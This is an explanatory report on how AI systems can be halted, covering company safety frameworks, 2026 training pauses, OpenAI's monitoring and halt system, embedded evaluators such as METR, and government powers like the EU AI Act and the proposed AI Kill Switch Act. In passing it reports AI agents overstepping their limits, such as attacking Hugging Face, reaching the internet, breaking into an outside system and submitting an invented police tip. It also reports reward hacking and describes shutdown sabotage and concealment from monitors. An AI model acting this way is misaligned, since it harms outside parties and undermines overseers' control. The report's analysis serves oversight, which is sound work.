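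The hospital can cut the agent's access to the supplier's website without asking anyone, but if the agent also has an email account, it may then order by email. The AI company could stop responding to this agent's requests, so the agent would receive no new instructions. It could also shut down the servers that run the model, but that would cut off every other customer.

Cutting the power stops the local machines at once, but it may destroy the logs needed to find out what the agent did. The hospital would therefore probably do best to disconnect the agent's tools first, because that prevents new orders and leaves the program and its records intact. Next, it could ask the AI company to stop the model. It could then copy the logs and, last, shut down the server. Perez found no law, standard or company framework that specifies a sequence for these steps.

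Being able to halt a system at several points also gives some protection when people are unavailable. If the hospital's engineer and the AI company each respond nine times out of ten, independently, at least one of them can cut off new orders in 99% of cases. This is only a partial halt, though, and a complete one needs both to respond, which happens in 81% of cases.

The list of six is not exhaustive. In OpenAI's July test, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez counts that channel as a further halting point, because closing it would have cut the agents off from one another.

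An opinion article in Gulf News points out that a company that stops its own service does not stop versions of its model that others run independently. If anyone can download a model, its developer cannot halt the copies, and that job falls to whoever runs each one. The article also describes August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models, so stopping the agent's own process may not be enough.

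A capable system may also work against a halt, so the means of stopping it must lie outside its reach.

### Leaving the system in a safe state

At Lac-Mégantic, the air brakes failed after firefighters shut down the engine, but the train would have stayed in place if enough hand brakes had been applied. Organisations that run AI agents need a similar safeguard, one that keeps the situation safe without depending on the system they may have to halt.

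Suppose an agent installing software updates has to switch off a firewall, which keeps intruders out of a network, for ten minutes. If an engineer halts the agent in the third minute, the firewall stays off because nothing else will switch it back on. If the firewall had its own timer to switch it back on after ten minutes, an engineer who didn't know about the update could halt the agent at any moment without leaving the network open for long.

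The halting point also affects the result. Cutting off the agent's tools would prevent it from restoring the firewall, while refusing it new tasks would let it finish the update. Refusing new tasks is safer if the agent is just slow, but more dangerous if an attacker has taken control of it.

Before the agent restarts, someone must also check what it left behind. Gulf News recommends that staff look for unfinished transactions, correct the records and find out whether scheduled work is still active. Technical staff usually know how to disconnect a system, and other departments know what the interruption will affect, so they should agree beforehand who may stop it and who may approve a restart.

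### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes how they will handle models with dangerous abilities. Perez compared the current versions.

| Framework | Promised step | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Delay development and deployment "as needed" | Applies in two of three scenarios about what competitors are doing |
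| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | Withhold deployment | The risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | A model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability |

None of the three provides for halting a model that is already running. They govern decisions to keep developing a model and to release it, but set no trigger for withdrawing it once customers are using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 is a little more specific, requiring developers to describe how they would undo a release or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every user. But Perez notes that the standard assumes the capacity to stop exists and does not require anyone to build it.

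The companies do have that capacity for models on their own servers. In June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The frameworks lack both a trigger for withdrawing a model and a named person who must act on it.

In all three frameworks, the company itself judges whether the trigger has been met. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

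The wording leaves a lot to that judgement, as the Astra case shows. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in hacking. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This may well be consistent with the framework, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached" and the framework requires only that OpenAI specify the safeguards before development resumes. The continued development would still surprise a reader who expected "halt further development" to mean a full stop.

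The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop alone if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and summarises his defence of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei argues more generally that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices when its models are among the best. A company that stops alone gives up some of that influence, and a less careful rival may take its place. The argument has some force, but it also means that Anthropic's promise weakens as competition increases.

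Both companies have written a second framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act, uses legal thresholds for computing power, and extends to internal use only in some cases. Calvin objects that Anthropic's equivalent contains nothing binding on internal use. That is a serious gap because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test of models that OpenAI had not released for that purpose.

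### The halts of 2026

Companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed the Hugging Face attack. Several affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
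|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | The attack | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied, and many were still paused on 18 August | A separate safety decision on each type of work |
| OpenAI, announced in August | The attack, and the evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
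| OpenAI, announced in August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking | Training of Mythos Preview, which the company rolled back | Not given | Not given |
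| Anthropic, April | Not given | Reinforcement learning environments in production use | Not given | Not given |

None of these accounts names the person or committee that ordered the halt. OpenAI also declined to say when its August slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to *The Guardian*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the attack.

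Reward hacking, which triggered Anthropic's February delay, occurs when a model finds ways to earn high rewards without doing what its developers intended. The company disclosed that delay and the April one only on 31 August, as Perez notes. Less than two weeks earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* had reported Anthropic's position that it did not need to slow down. Companies may therefore halt their own work more often than the public record suggests. Outsiders can't learn from an undisclosed halt or check whether the company fixed the problem before resuming.

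OpenAI's September pause casts some doubt on the conditions under which it resumed work in August. It had tightened the isolation of its research systems from the internet, yet a month later a research model gained some internet access. Either the new controls failed or they did not yet cover that model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, gave a somewhat different background to the pause, reporting that it followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside OpenAI could test.

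During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after concerns raised by its researchers reached people with the authority to act. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within authorised limits. Beaumont quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic restricted some of its testing in October. In one test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to produce examples of how to interact with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and submitted it to the police, whose system treated it as spam. The instructions had prohibited several sensitive actions but not mentioned submitting forms. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Anthropic then restricted internet access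 in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports a narrower restriction, with the company temporarily stopping many evaluations that had internet access and adding real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed it.

All of these halts affected training, testing or release. In these cases, no company withdrew a model on its own initiative while customers were already using it, which fits the gap in the companies' frameworks. Most of the halts followed an incident, so they could limit any repeat but not prevent the original harm.

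### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts makes a pause the default and is more precise than anything in the frameworks. The safety, security and research teams on call make the decision, so no executive has to approve the pause. OpenAI requires the monitoring behind this rule when its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The announcement sets no such deadline for a released model.

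The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot for a company short of chips, and it gives managers a reason to narrow the monitoring if no incidents occur.

OpenAI's central halt system takes up to 35 seconds to cut off a job's output. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take one or two more actions in that time, but they would take about 160 in the hour that OpenAI allows for issuing an alert and ruling out a false alarm. The system stops the model's output, the first halting point, so requests already sent to other systems may still go through.

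OpenAI has also introduced staged reviews. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are natural places to stop, because the model cannot move to the next stage unless somebody approves it. They are less useful against failures within a stage. The July attack, for example, happened during research, before such a review would have been due.

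### Should the company judge its own triggers?

The main argument for leaving the decision with the company is that it can halt everything faster than any outsider could. During an internal test, the company usually controls the model, the tools and the servers, or rents the servers from a cloud company that follows its instructions. OpenAI missed one running version of its experimental models for ten days, but a regulator would have been even less likely to find it.

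Company staff also see unreleased models, failed experiments and internal warnings long before anyone else. And companies sometimes give up a competitive advantage for safety. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, and that the delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months. In the meantime, selected partners used the models to secure their software. This is Anthropic's own account, and thezvi suspects that circumstances left the company little choice in several of the cases Amodei lists. Still, a company that cared only about immediate revenue would have released the models sooner.

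Anthropic's risk assessments illustrate the weakness of companies judging the risks of their own models. In August the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger from its models as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the section on models that act against their developers' intentions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

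The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt outweighs the reassurance of the current rating, because a trigger is only useful if someone would notice that it had been met. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the rating could be outdated by the next model. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

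The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic can miss failures in its own safeguards. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A Claude model broke into an outside system in January, but the incident came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 records of tests and found three such incidents. It missed a set of records containing a fourth, and found them while collecting material to share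 with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

### A disputed threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

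METR's researchers, who had much deeper access to data and staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

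Within days, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that the company could not say this with confidence after METR's estimate. The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because the estimate has a wide range and concerned a somewhat stronger internal model. An honest company could read the evidence either way, but a company about to release a product has a strong reason to conclude that the threshold has not yet been reached.

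Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Updating is sensible when old tests become too easy, but it means that the same company sets the threshold, measures whether a model has met it, and may revise it between models.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Perez notes that OpenAI's chief executive also committed his company to the evaluator arrangement.

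Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic had given up the right to veto METR's findings but could still require narrowly defined redactions. METR could dispute these redactions publicly but could not reveal what they covered.

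Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Redactions can still make findings hard to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the embedding plan, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. He may be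 right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the evidence in confidence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges these ties and the research centre it shares with some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor has a government's legal powers, and the bank cannot choose a different supervisor.

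The objection is right about authority but too dismissive of the rest. METR was willing to publish the view that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, and preparing records for METR exposed an incident that Anthropic's search had missed. In the terms used for the hospital, the evaluators have standing and some access to evidence, but no authority to stop anything. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, so a published review is too slow to replace a halt in an emergency.

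A company could give its embedded evaluators limited authority to stop work, such as the right to pause one training run or test for 48 hours. Senior managers could end the pause early only by giving the board written reasons. A mistaken pause would delay the work by two days, much less than the two weeks OpenAI chose in August. The authority would be useless if evaluators expected to lose their access after using it, so the company would have to give up the right to remove them for pausing in good faith.

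## What powers do governments have to halt an AI system?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department covering two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive required the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate out those users, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

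Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. A hospital whose purchasing agent ran on Fable would have lost the agent without warning on a Friday evening. The hospital could have switched the agent to one of Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, but only if someone had already tested the agent with that model.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, it found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak.

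Anthropic objected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it also objected to the procedure and called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Based on the facts Anthropic disclosed, the order looks like a false stop. But Anthropic is the main public source of those facts, and it was losing customers. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

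The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and access to Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak. Perez considers this staged return, tied to evidence of a repair, better than what most laws on stopping AI provide, because they contain almost nothing about restarting it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government had no more suitable power. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, does not specify who may halt a deployment and expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Also in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, because the government asked it to. The request rested only on voluntary agreements.

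### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed 40 instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which can be a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build the capacity to halt into the system. The other 33 either do not address halting or address it in unenforceable terms.

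Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, one of Korea's two laws and Vietnam's law apply to a system in operation. The rest apply to a service or its use. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, regulators may order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct illegal content. A 2026 Chinese measure on human-like chatbots goes somewhat further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records.

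Seven out of 40 is a poor guide to governments' power in practice. Perez left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and the 40 don't include export controls either. The survey therefore doesn't cover the US government's halt in June or the aviation rules behind the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Governments can use general laws to stop an AI system, but these laws seldom specify which part of it to halt or what would justify a restart.

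### Europe, Korea and Vietnam

The EU AI Act divides the work of stopping among several parties. The table sets its main provisions beside those of Korea and Vietnam.

| Provision | Who may act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | The system does not perform as intended | The system in operation |
| EU, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Reason to think that the system presents a risk | That organisation's use of it |
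| EU, Article 79 | A national market authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Its sale, and its use if there is a recall |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | The availability of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system in operation |
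| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | The system in operation, or its place on the market |

"High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give its overseers a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for suspending it. Perez stresses that no public authority may press the button. The hospital's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the hospital might have no legal right to a button either.

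Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a dangerous, non-compliant system must require the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days and must act itself if the operator does not. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, so the authority can indirectly stop a running system. But this process is too slow to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a company's data in nine seconds.

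Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. It lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. A voluntary code also commits each company to withdraw its model if the company itself judges the risks unacceptable, and lists loss of human control as one such risk.

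Korea's provision comes closest to a public kill switch. Since 2020 the head of any central government agency has been able to require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to run it.

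Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how the emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that nobody had worked that out in the six years since the country adopted it.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws on who must stop what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A state agency can also order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. The law's weakness is that these measures may not apply until someone has been harmed. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply. The agency may request their suspension as soon as it determines that they risk serious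 harm, so it can act earlier against them than against new systems.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a dedicated federal power to halt AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers a system only if its development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

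These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graded scheme, from slowing the model or disabling one capability up to suspension and full shutdown. One measure is to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which the hospital would have needed in June.

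The department could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

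Only the second requires any harm, so the department would not have to wait for deaths. The fourth is so broad that even reward hacking might qualify, and companies often find cases of it. The bill sets no standard of proof for the determination. Its main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The definition is also too narrow because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test whose agents reach the internet no longer qualifies. But "other structured testing" is undefined, and the rule that a company must offer the system to outsiders would still be a problem.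 It would be simpler to cover any incident that affects outside systems, wherever it began.

The bill would not clearly have covered the June case either. A user who gets around a model's safeguards has not made the model sabotage a shutdown or hide from a monitor, and nobody had shown any damage.

A company would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider an order, but the petition would not suspend the order. The department would then have five days to answer, and its silence would count as a refusal. A company halted by mistake could therefore wait a week for a first answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

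Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must go to court to keep its order in force beyond 60 days. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the burden of going to court falls on the company. The bill requires the company to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and it requires officials to verify this. It sets no conditions for restarting the system.

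A company that defies an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would be severe for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from the system. For one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system, even the maximum fine would be less than a day's revenue. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

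In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and his election to the House Democratic leadership may help the bill in the next session.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to the Commerce Department. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred, and because the power applies to development, it could cover an internal test. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and that its Republican sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

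### California's change of mind

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, he asked state agencies to recommend how to require one. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security controls.

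The agencies answered in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their proposals, which include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to show that they can shut down their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

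UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the system, to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

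| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Trigger | An incident has already occurred outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| What would stop | A system on offer to customers | The company's AI development | The model |
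| Status | In committee | In committee | Not yet a bill |

California's version is the better of the two that spell out a procedure, because officials could act before an incident, would need stronger evidence, and would have to lift the order when the emergency ended. But that duty is weaker than an expiry date, because the officials who issued the order would presumably also judge whether the danger had passed. A developer who disagreed would have to go back to court and prove that it had.

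California currently has no such power. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Congress could also override any state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, although one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

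If both a state and the federal government gained the power to halt an AI system, they might disagree about using it. Suppose California halts a model, but the Commerce Department has seen the same evidence and wants it kept running for the country's cyber-defence. No published proposal is known to settle which order prevails. A company would have more time than the pilots near Überlingen, who had seconds to choose between conflicting instructions, but it would still need a rule for which order to follow.

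### Reports that lead to no action

Most American laws on advanced AI only require companies to report incidents. Under California's current law, SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent (California Assembly, 2025). The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot order a halt. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks the law, for example by not reporting. According to an earlier Assembly committee analysis, the bill, unlike the one vetoed in 2024, did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

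| Law or proposal | Deadline for a report | What the recipient may do next |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | Nothing that halts the system |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Nothing that halts the system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | Require a correction, withdrawal or recall |
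| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| California's recommendations | 48 hours | Order a shutdown |

Even the shortest reporting deadline in force would do little in a fast emergency if the recipient has no power to act on the report. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than the EU's usual 15 days, but a European authority that receives a report has powers to act on it. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but customers who could disconnect their own agents may not learn of the danger from the report.

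Many incidents never reach this stage. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the reporting duty in SB 53 covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under that law.

The July attack also shows what faster reporting could achieve. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out, so no reporting deadline that started then could have shortened the attack. But OpenAI had overlooked one version of the experimental model, which kept running until 29 July. With 15 days to report, the company would have had until 4 August, after it had found that version. If the report had been due within 48 hours, on 22 July, an agency with the authority to order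 a shutdown and inspect the result would have had a week in which it might have found the model first.

### Companies that refuse, and officials who misuse the power

The strongest reason to give governments the power to halt an AI system is that a company may refuse to stop. CalMatters says California's proposed shutdown order is meant for such cases. None of the major companies openly refused a government's order to halt a model in 2026, and Anthropic obeyed one that it thought unjustified, so the power would mostly be a safeguard against future refusals. It is still worth having, because companies are biased against halting their own products and their safety frameworks have a gap on models already in use.

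The June order is another argument for a specific law on halting AI systems. Without one, officials worried about a model will use whatever authority they have, and export controls let them act without publishing a reason. A dedicated law could require a written finding and a way to restart the model. Anthropic asked for a statutory process, even though it had strong reason to oppose such powers after June.

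Officials could also use the power for political ends. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a member of the president's cabinet would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy, and hear the company's first appeal. The Act's trigger is broad enough to include an unintended goal, so an administration could probably find grounds to halt the product of a company it disliked. Putting an expiry date on the order and having an independent body decide on any renewal would limit the damage, but would not prevent the first order, which could drive away the company's customers.

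A government can also abuse an emergency power by failing to use it. WLRN reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A government that believes this may never order a halt, whatever the evidence. Giving states a separate power to halt a model would make it less likely that a necessary halt is missed, but more likely that an unnecessary one is ordered, because either government could act alone. One state's order could also affect users everywhere, since companies in California serve customers around the world.

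### Harm to people who depend on the model

A mistaken shutdown does more harm when more people rely on the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that would have to keep working through a shutdown. A full halt should therefore require stronger evidence when more people rely on the model.

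Narrower orders reduce this problem. Suppose a dangerous flaw would do 99 units of harm, while acting on a false alarm would do 33 if officials withdrew the model from everyone and 1 if they blocked only its cybersecurity functions. By the earlier formula, officials should order the full withdrawal only if the chance of danger is above 25% (33 ÷ 132), but they should order the partial block if the chance is above 1% (1 ÷ 100) and the block would also prevent the harm. A government that can order only a full withdrawal must either act on weak evidence or wait too long.

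A narrow order is useful only if the company can carry it out, and in June Anthropic could not. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain controls over individual accounts and uses. Those controls would make some narrow orders possible, but they would not show which users are foreign.

### Who would judge the evidence?

Governments know much less about these models than the companies do. In June, officials and Anthropic examined what was apparently the same jailbreak and reached opposite conclusions, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither is an outside technical expert.

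California's answer is to license independent organisations that test models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials would then see the kind of evidence Anthropic removed from METR's published report. The testers' independence is also a concern. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues. The panel suggested the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

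An agency that rarely uses a power is slow to build expertise in using it. Officials could run drills in which a company disables a model for a few test accounts on request. The drills would show how long an order takes to carry out, which nobody outside the companies now knows.

### Models beyond an order's reach

A halt order binds only those the law covers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so the company itself would have to shut the model down. This keeps the government out of private systems and leaves the shutdown to people who understand them. But one of the triggers for an order is sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and if a model has already defeated the company's controls, ordering the company to use them achieves little. Officials would then need help from whoever supplies the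 servers or the network, and the bill covers those suppliers only if they meet its tests themselves.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to halt. A company that gives its model away may not earn the $500 million that would bring it under the bill. The bill requires the department to consider how companies distribute their models when it updates the definitions each year. A wider definition would cover more developers, but the copies would keep running on other people's machines, many of them in other countries.

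For such a model, a government would have to send orders to cloud companies one by one and ask other governments to do the same. This could cut off much of the computing power of a large operation, such as hundreds of agents attacking a company, but it would not stop someone running a small model on their own computer. A power to halt is most useful before release, while the developer still holds the only copy, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not apply to a model at that stage.

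## Who can act when the harm builds up slowly?

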